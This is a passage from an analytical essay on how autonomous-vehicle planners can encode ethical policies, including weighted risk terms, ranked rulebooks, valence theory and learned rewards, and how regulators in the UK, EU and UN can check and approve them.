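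The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* gives more specific reasons for not setting a numerical standard. A respondent to the call for evidence and a workshop participant had suggested one, such as requiring AVs to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government replied that no self-driving vehicles operate at scale in Great Britain, so companies could not soon collect enough data for statistically significant results. Accident rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable.

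These are good reasons for not setting a target for collisions, but a much weaker defence of "disproportionate", because the numbers missing from that sentence are inputs to the software. A company does not need crash statistics to find out the weight its planner gives a cyclist's risk, or the confidence level at which its cameras report a person. When it applies for authorisation, it already knows any numbers it set itself, and it can estimate any that the software learned in training by testing the vehicle's choices in simulation. The government could leave the terms open in the principles and still require each applicant to state the numbers it has used and its reasons for them.

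## Building a decision model from the policy

The numbers an applicant can state depend on how it built its decision model. If the planner adds up penalties, the applicant can disclose their weights. If it follows ordered rules, the applicant can disclose their ranking. If it learned from examples, the applicant may have little to disclose beyond training data and test results. The requirement to *protect human life first and treat road users fairly* illustrates these differences. Most of the published codes contain both parts in some form, but none explains how to compute them.

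### Adding up weighted risks

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built scores trajectories with a weighted sum. It puts human life first by leaving property damage out of the harm estimate and by ignoring comfort and progress whenever no trajectory meets the normal standard. In ordinary driving, however, the sum includes risk, discomfort and delay. The planner can therefore choose a slightly more dangerous trajectory because it saves time, as long as the risk stays within the maximum acceptable level. People make the same trade-off when they drive, but a policy stated only as "life first" leaves it out.

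Fairness is calculated from four terms, in which R is a person's risk, H is the harm they would suffer in a collision, and n is the number of road users.

| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n | Penalises a high average risk |
| Equality | J_E = average difference between two people's risks | Penalises unequal risks |
| Maximin | J_M = (largest H)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 | Penalises severe harm to anyone, however unlikely |
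| Responsibility | J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r from 0 to just under 1 | Discounts the risk of people who caused the danger |

The planner combines them as

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

(The preprint repeats J_B in the last place, where it would cancel the first term, but the explanation makes clear that J_R belongs there.)

In the earlier example of the AV between the truck and the pedestrian, the path nearer the truck carried a risk of 8 in a million for the pedestrian and 6 in a million for the passenger. On the other path, their risks were 16 and 3 in a million. The Bayes term is 7 in a million for the first path and 9.5 for the second, and the equality term is 2 for the first and 13 for the second, so the path nearer the truck is better on both terms. The maximin term is the same for both paths because the worst possible harm on each is 0.8, to the pedestrian.

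The maximin term ignores probability, so it starts from 0.8 while the other terms are a few millionths. With equal weights, it would outweigh them whenever two paths differed in their worst possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise the harm to the power γ, which would have to be about 50 to shrink 0.8 to the scale of everyday risks. But γ also determines how a serious injury compares with a slightly worse one. With γ at 50, a harm of 0.7 counts for roughly an eight-hundredth of a harm of 0.8.

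The responsibility term relies on a "reachable set", the area a road user could physically get to without breaking a traffic rule. If someone could reach the site of a possible collision only by breaking a rule, the planner assigns them responsibility for part of their own risk. Drivers also get a small share of responsibility for bringing a heavy machine onto the road, and a driver who runs into the car in front gets more. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the responsibility term will discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road just because they know an AV will stop.

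They acknowledge the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's objection that a car can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for her life. I'd add that it can't distinguish either from a child chasing a ball. The software has no information about the child's age, so it complies with the German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics, but children would probably receive the discount more often than adults.

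The published formula also has a flaw, because it divides the Bayes term, but not the responsibility term, by the number of road users. With four road users, a pedestrian's risk enters the Bayes term at a quarter of its value, but if her r is 0.5, the responsibility term subtracts half of it. Together, the two terms then reward the planner for endangering her. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the terms equal weight to prevent this. Dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users as well would fix the flaw.

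Geisslinger and colleagues' tests could not have revealed the problem, because they left out the responsibility term. The team ran 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations, some recorded on real roads in the United States, Europe and China and some constructed to be dangerous. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the AV. The team gave the remaining terms equal weights and compared their planner with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the AV's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

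Since most risks were close to zero, Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The AV's own risks were similar under the ethical and the selfish planner, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical one. In the simulated crashes, however, the benefit to vulnerable road users was much less marked. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. The results are decent evidence that the planner shifts estimated risk as intended, but not yet that it prevents injuries. The article also doesn't report the planner's computing time.

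The policy did not specify the weights, the exponent, the maximum risk or the degrees of responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to set these values, and suggest that countries or even individual users might choose different ones.

### Whose view of the risk

In February 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues criticised this planner for calculating risk only from the AV's perspective, although the same encounter can be riskier for one party than for the other. The criticism is only partly right, because Geisslinger and colleagues do calculate each party's harm separately. However, they account only for the AV's uncertainty about other people, not for other people's uncertainty about the AV.

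To include that second kind of uncertainty, Tolksdorf and colleagues ran each scenario seven times. The AV minimised only its own risk in one run, only other people's risk in three, and the average of the two in another three. In each set of three, the other drivers were slightly, moderately or very unsure of the AV's next move. Most of the scenarios (547 of 683) were T-junctions. In one of these, the AV had to turn left through traffic. It turned before the next car arrived when it minimised only its own risk, but otherwise it stopped and let the car pass.

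Minimising average risk is fair only in that it counts each party to a possible collision equally. It includes no equality or maximin term, yet it reduced other people's risk by more than it increased the AV's. Including everyone in the sum may therefore provide much of what people want from a fair planner. Someone would still have to decide how much uncertainty to assume a cyclist has about the car behind her, which no policy mentions.

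### Putting rules in order

Developers who never want comfort to outweigh safety can rank their rules instead of weighting them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, did this in its vehicles. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, where 0 means full compliance. For the rule against harming people, the score could be the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. The system doesn't rule out any outcome completely, because a car with only bad options must still take one of them.

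If the score for speeding is the time spent above the limit, a car that has to speed while overtaking scores best by going as fast as it can, because it then spends less time speeding. Multiplying the time by the excess speed removes this incentive.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order, here the relation "ranks at least as high as". This relation is a pre-order because every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Unlike a complete ranking, a pre-order can leave two rules incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they aren't tied.

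In one of the examples, an obstacle stands in the AV's lane and the rulebook has four rules:

```
              Don't get blocked
              /               \
     Stay in lane      Keep clear of obstacles
              \               /
              Take a short path
```

The AV has four trajectories to choose from. Each violation scores 1, except that the last column ranks the paths by length.

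| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: drive up to the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| c: cross the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| d: cross it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule. Trajectory c does worse than a on lane keeping and length, but better on blockage, which ranks above both, so c beats a. It also beats d, because it does better on length and the two are otherwise equal. But c and b are incomparable, because c does worse on lane keeping, b does worse on clearance, and they do equally well on blockage, the only rule that ranks above those two. If a developer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the AV takes b and squeezes past. If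 the developer ranks clearance above lane keeping, it takes c and crosses the line.

This can reveal a gap in a policy. Suppose a regulator splits "protect human life" into two unranked rules, one to keep the cyclist's risk low and one to keep the passenger's risk low. In the last section's example of passing a cyclist, the concentrated path gives the cyclist a risk of 0.30 and the passenger a risk of 0, while the shared path gives them risks of 0.18 and 0.17. The two paths are incomparable because each is better under one of the rules. The vehicle would take the shared path if the regulator ranked the cyclist's rule higher, and the concentrated path if it ranked the passenger's rule higher.

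Censi and colleagues also allow a developer to merge rules of equal rank into a single score, if the score rises whenever one violation gets worse and the other does not improve. The sum of the two risks meets this condition and selects the concentrated path. The difference between them does not, because it can fall when one person's risk rises and nobody's falls. A developer who wants equality must therefore write it as a separate rule and decide where it ranks.

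Besides merging rules, a developer may add a priority between two existing rules or add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook. This would suit regulation well, because a government could publish a short, partial rulebook and each manufacturer could complete it without contradicting it. Censi and colleagues think that engineers should not choose the priorities on safety and liability, which belong in national or global rules after an informed public debate.

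One of their planning experiments shows how much such a priority can matter. An AV is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both coming slowly towards it. The AV can brake at 3.5 metres per second squared at most, so it needs almost 13 metres to stop and will hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the AV into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that would be the AV's fault counted as worse than those somebody else caused, the planner kept the AV in its lane, where it hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side. Under this second rulebook, the AV crashes harder in order to avoid blame, which is difficult to reconcile with putting life first.

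nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups.

The 2019 paper treats the planner as a black box. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a method for steering and accelerating a realistic simulated car. The method drops incomparable rules, so any two rules either tie or have a clear order. The software first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest-ranking group and tries again, working upwards until it finds a feasible trajectory. Each optimisation step usually took less than a hundredth of a second, but the number of combinations of relaxed groups to try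 can double with every additional priority group.

Xiao and colleagues tested eight rules in three scenarios with pedestrians, parked cars and moving traffic. In the third, the software relaxed only the minimum speed, the lowest-ranking rule, and the AV stopped behind a parked car. This was correct under the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might not be desirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort to let the AV drive around the car. Human drivers make such exceptions without noticing. Under a ranking, a large gain on a lower rule can't justify a small violation of a higher one unless somebody adds thresholds, as Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the 2019 paper, later did.

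### Competing claims

Ethical Valence Theory starts from people instead of rules. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that everyone on the road has a claim on the vehicle not to harm them, and that the claim grows with the injury they would suffer. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds it to protect that kind of road user. A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between the people inside the AV and those outside. Two of the possible profiles are:

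- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence, unless this puts the AV's passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

The harm to a person is the change in their speed in the collision, multiplied by a factor for their vulnerability. A collision counts as severe if it would seriously injure at least roughly one person in ten. Evans and colleagues put this threshold at a speed change of 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for people in a head-on crash. To allow for error, they usually give a manoeuvre a 0.8 probability of succeeding and assume that it otherwise ends in a neighbouring one. Aiming at a pedestrian therefore carries some expected harm to the AV's own passengers, because the AV might hit a car or a wall instead.

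In a worked example by Evans and colleagues, an AV with three passengers can hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. They calculated the choice for both profiles at two speeds, and the first two rows below show their results. The last two rows show the choices under simpler rules, which use the same expected harms but count each vehicle once and give everyone the same valence.

| Decision rule | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
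|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Pedestrian | Wall |
| Threshold egoism | Wall | Pedestrian |
| Lowest total harm | Wall (14.21 against 16.71) | Wall (5.42 against 6.71) |
| Smallest harm to the worst-off party | Pedestrian (12.57 against 12.64) | Pedestrian (4.51 against 4.86) |

At the higher speed, the altruistic car runs over the pedestrian and the egoistic one drives into the wall, because each profile protects its favoured party only up to the severity threshold and then switches entirely to protecting the other. Evans and colleagues admit that the switch may look extreme and that many compromises are possible. A passenger who picked "altruism" from a menu would surely not expect the car to run over the pedestrian, and doing so would probably break Germany's rule against putting occupants ahead of other people.

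The simpler rules are just as fragile. The worst-off rule selects the pedestrian at 54 km/h by a margin of 0.07, far less than the uncertainty in any injury model. Counting every occupant separately would switch the lowest-total rule's choice to the pedestrian at both speeds.

The example ranks people partly by age, which the German code forbids. Evans and colleagues quote the ban and suggest ranking types of road user by vulnerability instead. That would not change what the altruistic car does, since a pedestrian would still rank first. They also hold that claims should not be added up across people, yet when they compare two vehicles, their valences favor the one with more high-ranking occupants.

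The original theory applied only to dilemmas. Its sequel, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), extends the valences to ordinary driving. It multiplies the planner's penalty for getting close to someone by a weight for that person's claim, so the AV slows down or leaves more room near people with strong claims. For dilemmas, it offers three decision rules. The utilitarian rule minimises the weighted total of harm, and the egalitarian rule also penalises a high variance in harm. The contractarian rule keeps to the traffic code, spares people who had no part in the situation, and then reduces the largest expected harm while holding everybody else's below a danger threshold. The chapter reports no tests, so it is hard to tell how much difference the valences would make on a normal street.

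Its title refers to the view that machines don't understand dignity or fairness and so don't make ethical decisions. People make those decisions when they choose the valences and the profile. I think this is a good way to describe any of these models, because then nobody can say that the car decided.

### Learning from costs and from people

In all the models so far, engineers specify how the car should compare trajectories. With reinforcement learning, the software learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) separates the reward from an ethical cost. The reward covers normal driving, such as speed, progress and smoothness, while the ethical cost consists of Geisslinger and colleagues' Bayes, equality and maximin terms. The software must learn to collect as much reward as it can while keeping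 the expected ethical cost of a drive below a limit.

Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the software would hardly learn from them, so Li and Okhrin replay them more often during training. Without this, the software did not learn to meet the cost limit. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo's vehicles recorded in American cities and tested it on another 75. The table shows the average risks for two versions, one trained with the ethical cost and one trained with only the AV's own risk as the cost.

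| Cost limit | Risk to others, ethical | Risk to others, selfish | AV's own risk, ethical | AV's own risk, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

A version without any risk cost posed a risk of 0.398 to others and 0.082 to the AV, so including risk at all made the biggest difference. Li and Okhrin emphasise that the ethical version was also safer for the AV than the selfish one, but this holds only for the two stricter limits, not for the loosest. The risks also varied from scene to scene, often by as much as the averages, so I wouldn't conclude much from the smaller gaps. In one scene, the ethical version stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic, while the versions without the full method tried to overtake.

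The rewards contain moral choices too. Arriving earns 25 points, hitting a vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as leaving the road. Only the ethical cost can therefore make driving off the road preferable to hitting a pedestrian. The limit applies to the expected cost over a whole drive, so one person can still face a high risk in a single manoeuvre if the rest of the driving is safe. A policy that capped the risk to each person would need a different constraint.

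Training can also use people's judgements in place of a formula. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) describes a component that takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. People compared pairs of outcomes and marked the more ethical one, and a reward model learned from these comparisons to score actions. The component was then trained to maximise a reward, with 70% coming from these scores and 30% from fixed safety rules. Companies use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots.

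Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. The component took the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in 17 of the 40 test cases (42.5%). Always swerving left would have done so in half of the 200 scenarios. In about half of the cases the component sacrificed the AV instead, which the human raters had tended to favour. Accuracy rose substantially when Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback.

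They conclude that the method learns ethics as people live it, not as philosophers define it. The experiment had only two raters, both students, so it cannot support so broad a claim. It does show how easily such training can replace a written requirement with a rater's preferences. A ministry that asked for the fewest casualties would have received a car that tended to sacrifice its passengers, and nothing in the software would have shown the discrepancy. Nobody had screened the raters' preferences either, as a drafter would have to do with public preferences before putting them into a policy.

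A second version had a duty-based goal, which Mbrice and colleagues took to mean always staying on course. The component learned to do this reliably, but a program that ignored its input would have scored just as well. Mbrice and colleagues treat the result only as a check that the training worked.

### Rules for end-to-end driving

Some developers train a single neural network to turn sensor data into a trajectory or even steering commands. In such an end-to-end system, engineers don't write a cost function for choosing between manoeuvres, so there is no obvious place to apply a policy. If there were no way to apply one, most of the work on rulebooks and risk weights would soon be obsolete.

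Rules can describe what a vehicle does without describing how it decides. Censi and colleagues therefore defined their rules on observable outcomes and left out the software's internal states. The rule "leave the cyclist at least 1.5 metres" applies equally to a neural network and a hand-written planner.

Developers can use such rules at three points. During training, they can turn the rules into a cost function, as Li and Okhrin did. While the car is driving, a separate program can check the trajectories that the network proposes. Waymo describes something similar in its own system, where the component that generates trajectories also supplies signals for checking them. After a drive or a simulation, engineers can compare what the car did with what it could have done. Xiao and colleagues' method does this for any given trajectory, and rejects it if it finds another that the car could have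 driven and that ranks better under the rules. In one test, it rejected a hand-drawn path that came slightly too close to a moving vehicle (a violation score of 0.01) because the car could have avoided this by driving much more slowly.

A checker that runs during the drive can only choose among the trajectories the network proposes or fall back on something simple such as braking. It can rank twenty proposals, but if the network offers only one, it cannot choose a fairer way past the cyclist. The checker also needs the cyclist's position. A network that goes straight from images to steering may produce no list of road users, so the developer needs a second system to detect them, and that system can miss the cyclist too. Li and Okhrin avoided this problem by giving their software accurate positions for everyone nearby.

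The objection is right that, in an end-to-end system, a written rule can filter or shape the driving but doesn't generate it. The policy is still useful because a regulator can require the check and specify the rules it applies.

### What speaks for each approach

| Approach | What the policy did not supply | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted risks | Weights, maximum risk, the maximin exponent, degrees of responsibility | Handles small everyday risks, with 2,000 simulated scenarios behind it |
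| Risk from each person's perspective | How well other people can predict the AV, and how far risk counts against speed | Includes the uncertainty of the people the AV drives past |
| Ordered rules | The ranking, and a violation score for every rule | Shows where the policy is silent, and lets a government publish part of the answer |
| Competing claims | Valences, severity thresholds and the moral profile | Gives each person's interests a separate place in the calculation |
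| Learning with an ethical cost | Rewards, cost terms and the cost limit | Copes with real traffic without a formula for each situation |
| Learning from human feedback | Whose judgements to use, and how much they count | Can pick up considerations that nobody thought to write down |

For a company that has to satisfy a published policy, I would start with ordered rules. They are the only approach here whose priorities a regulator could read directly. There is also a proof that later refinements preserve those priorities, which matters a lot when software changes every few weeks. Human feedback is the weakest candidate on current evidence, and Ethical Valence Theory needs testing before anyone could rely on it.

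A decision model can combine ranking and weighting. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sorts trajectories into classes before it adds up any costs, so it contains a short ranking. A rulebook can use a weighted sum wherever several rules share a rank. A developer therefore needs the policy to state which considerations may be traded against each other and which may not. For the requirement at the start of this section, the statement could read: "Above the maximum acceptable risk, an AV must not accept any increase in danger to a person for the sake of comfort or time. Below it, an AV must give the same weight to the same risk, whoever bears it." A programmer would still need a figure for the maximum, which would set the threshold between the two rules.

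## Checking that vehicles follow the policy

A company could publish a rule that its vehicles give equal weight to equal risks, whoever bears them, and still run a planner that gives a cyclist's risk half the weight. People on the street would probably not notice, because in many situations that planner would choose the same path as one that followed the rule. An inspector has to find situations in which the two would choose different paths.

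Suppose a vehicle can pass a cyclist on either of two equally fast and comfortable paths. The risks are invented and given per million passes.

- Wide gap: cyclist 10, passenger 7.
- Narrow gap: cyclist 14, passenger 4.

A planner that counts both people equally leaves the wide gap, because the total risk is 17 with the wide gap and 18 with the narrow one. A planner that gives the cyclist's risk a weight of 0.5 leaves the narrow gap, because the weighted total is then 11 with the narrow gap and 12 with the wide one. The choice changes at a break-even weight of 0.75, which is the passenger's gain of 3 divided by the cyclist's loss of 4. An inspector can simulate many scenes with different break-even weights to estimate how heavily the vehicle counts cyclists, even if it runs on a neural network with no explicit weight.

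The method depends on accurate risk estimates. A planner that gives cyclists' safety full weight but underestimates the chance of hitting them will make the same choices as one that gives their safety too little weight. Cyclists face the same danger in both cases, but engineers would have to fix a different part of the software.

### Ethical claims in a safety case

Such tests need to appear in the documents that a regulator reads. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander propose using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They add a branch to this argument whose top claim is that the vehicle behaves, and will continue to behave, in a way ethically appropriate for its environment.

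Menon and Alexander adapted four principles from a British defence standard. The company has to define its ethical requirements, preserve their intent when it breaks them down into technical ones, show that the vehicle satisfies them, and deal with any later behaviour that conflicts with them. A separate claim from the one about the vehicle's ethics covers the engineers' professional conduct, such as honesty and rigour, since an honest team could still build a car that puts its passengers first.

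An ordinary safety case can leave out the ethical choice between designs. British law requires companies to reduce a system's risk to as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs may meet this standard while putting different people at risk. For instance, more sensitive object detection protects pedestrians but causes more false alarms, which endanger drivers behind the vehicle. Menon and Alexander want the company to record its choice as a "risk profile", which specifies the risks that designers should reduce first.

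Two of the ten profiles are about fairness, and a company that promises only to be fair could follow either. Suppose cyclists face a risk of 12 and passengers a risk of 4, and the designers can remove 6 in total. Under "fairness in improvement", they take 3 off each, leaving cyclists at 9 and passengers at 1. Under "fairness in outcome", they reduce the highest risk first, so they take all 6 off the cyclists, leaving cyclists at 6 and passengers at 4.

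Here is how the cyclist's case might look in such a document.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the vehicle passes a cyclist, it counts her risk at least as heavily as the same risk to its passenger |
| Argument | A planner that discounted cyclists would leave the narrow gap in some scenes where this costs the cyclist more than it gains the passenger. This planner never does, and every vehicle on the road runs the version tested |
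| Evidence | Simulated passes with break-even weights from 0.25 to 0.95, the planner's scores for both paths, a comparison of its risk estimates with real crashes, and a log of software versions |
| Observation that would defeat the claim | A recorded pass in which the vehicle added more risk to the cyclist than it took off the passenger, with no gain in time or comfort |

Menon and Alexander's template doesn't include the last row, although it requires companies to look for behaviour that conflicts with their ethical requirements. The row is worth adding because a company writes its own safety case and will naturally collect evidence in its favour. If the company names the defeating observation in advance, a regulator knows what to search for in the vehicle's records.

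The template also leaves the choice of ethics to the developer. In one of Menon and Alexander's examples, a company gives children priority over adults in a dilemma because it fears the bad publicity of being the first to injure a child. The template limits this choice only by requiring the developer to claim that the vehicle's ethics comply with the law and social norms where it operates. That claim would fail in the European Union, as the type-approval rules below show. Menon and Alexander left testing the method on a working case study to future work, so it is unclear how well a real company's evidence would fit the template.

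### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases are about to become a standard part of approving AVs. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in Regulation No. 185, under a treaty whose member countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate treaty that includes the United States.

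UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* summarises what manufacturers must do:

- run a safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures that auditors check and that covers the driving system's whole life;
- show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and that the test environments themselves are credible;
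- monitor the vehicles after they go on sale and report on their performance; and
- fit a data storage system that records safety-relevant events.

The safety case brings together this evidence. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but the draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies this benchmark. Manufacturers may use different approaches, none of which is presumed to be better.

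This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but an assessor then mainly checks what the company has chosen to claim. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises another proposal for the guidance, under which assessors who run their own confirmatory tests may base the scenarios on the safety case's claims. If a company claims to count cyclists fully, the assessor has good reason to simulate the wide and narrow gaps, but the proposal gives no reason to run that test without such a claim.

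The published summaries of the UN rules mention no ethical requirement beyond freedom from unreasonable risk. They list obeying traffic rules and matching a competent human driver, but nothing about distributing risk between people or ignoring their personal characteristics. The outline of the draft in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, has no heading for ethics either. Summaries can omit clauses, so this is better evidence of what the rules emphasise than of everything they contain.

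Definitions can also involve ethical choices. The definition of a road user, for example, determines whose safety counts, even without an ethics clause. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

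The rules are not yet fully in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that Regulation No. 185 would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties objected within six months. That makes late January 2027 the likely date, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. NHTSA explains that under the other treaty, each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

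### What EU type approval forbids

The EU has had explicit ethical requirements since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical rules that a fully automated vehicle model must meet to receive type approval, which is official certification. When a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, point 2.1.1.1 of its second annex forbids the driving system from providing for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The next point, like the German decree, forbids putting the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants.

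The regulation forbids such weighting, but the ban is in the section on critical situations and applies when someone's life is unavoidably at risk. It does not clearly cover a car that routinely leaves less room for adults than for children. In ordinary driving, the regulation requires the system to give the highest priority to protecting human life, but does not specify how to compare one person's risk with another's.

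The regulation also requires the vehicle's collision-avoidance strategy to account for road users' vulnerability. This is easy to reconcile with the ban if vulnerability means being on foot or on a bicycle. Wheelchair users are harder to classify because the regulation lists them as a type of road user, but a disability is also a personal characteristic. The definitions do not settle which classification applies.

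A more serious gap is that the definition of "unreasonable risk" covers only the "overall level of risk". AVs would therefore pose no unreasonable risk in the invented city where they raised pedestrian deaths from 40 to 50 while total deaths fell. The manufacturer also sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. The application form has entries for these criteria, the test results and their uncertainty, and includes a declaration that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. It has no entry for how the planner weights different people, so an authority checking the ban on weighting has to ask the manufacturer for that information.

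*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the second annex, including the ban, unchanged. Its main purpose was to allow cars that park themselves to be approved in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year.

The new parking rules require a self-parking car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cross its path in the direction of travel, whereas the general rules require vehicles to avoid only reasonably foreseeable collisions. But the tests use the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer specified a figure 80 centimetres tall, the tests would not show whether the car stops for a crawling baby. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can require additional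 scenarios, so it could fix this gap in the tests if it noticed it.

### Britain's yearly report and the missing number

Approval tests show what a vehicle can do before it enters public use, so Britain has added a later check by requiring the transport secretary to publish a yearly report on the authorised fleet. The report will assess whether the vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, whether they have made British roads safer, and how far their performance is consistent with the safety principles.

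It will do so without a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance similar to that of the safest few per cent of them. Besides its doubts about small fleets and unreliable local records, the Department for Transport argued that collision figures are not yet available when the minister decides whether to authorise a vehicle. It also worried that a target might be set too high for anyone to reach.

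Its argument about small fleets is easy to test. Suppose that human drivers would have caused N events of some kind over the distance the fleet has driven. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about √N. To be 95% confident that the AVs' rate is really lower, their count has to fall short by at least 1.645 × √N. If the true rate is lower by a proportion d, the expected shortfall is d × N, so the fleet needs

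N = (1.645 / d)²

For a rate that is 20% lower, N is about 68, and even then the test succeeds only about half the time. If a fleet has no events, an N of 3 is enough, because the chance of seeing no events when three are expected is about 5%.

According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, more than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023. If Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, there was about one death per 80 million miles. The mileage estimates in the table are based on this rate. The other assumptions are one injury crash per million miles, a tenth of them involving a pedestrian, and 50,000 miles per car a year. The larger fleet is the size of the EU's yearly limit for one vehicle type.

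| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed | 100 cars | 1,500 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes, if the true rate is 20% lower | 68 million | 14 years | 11 months |
| Fewer pedestrian injury crashes, if the true rate is 20% lower | 680 million | 135 years | 9 years |
| Fewer deaths, if there are none at all | 240 million | 48 years | 3 years |
| Fewer deaths, if the true rate is 20% lower | 5.4 billion | 1,080 years | 72 years |

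The government's argument holds for deaths and for pilot fleets. It is much weaker for injury crashes once a company has about a thousand cars, and weaker still if AVs are far safer than human drivers. To confirm an injury-crash rate 85% lower than that of human drivers, the formula requires only the amount of driving in which humans would cause about four such crashes.

Crash figures come too late to inform authorisation, but not too late for the yearly report, which covers the past. Unreliable local records do not rule out a national target, because the department expects them to have little effect on national trends. The government already has such a target for all traffic. In January 2026 it promised to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65% by 2035.

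The lack of a benchmark is a better reason for caution. The yearly report has to compare AVs with careful and competent drivers, but collision statistics include drunk, tired and distracted ones. AVs that met a target of 20% fewer crashes than the average for all drivers might still crash more often than careful drivers do, and nobody has measured how much less often careful drivers crash.

*Ten Times Safer* argues instead that AVs should have to be ten times as safe as human drivers overall, and no worse than human drivers in any single set of operating conditions. The second condition is meant to stop a company from hiding dangerous driving in one neighbourhood behind a strong average. It is also harder to check, because each neighbourhood needs enough miles of its own. Even the overall target is hard to prove for deaths, because a fleet would have to drive 2.4 billion miles without one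 to show that its rate was below a tenth of the human rate.

Regulators can get answers sooner from leading indicators, which measure the danger that precedes a crash, such as short following distances. The European Commission tested some on a US dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Following distance was the best of those reported, with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Since AVs may react faster than people, the same distance may be less dangerous for them, so the link between following distance and injuries needs testing on AVs too.

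### What a good average can hide

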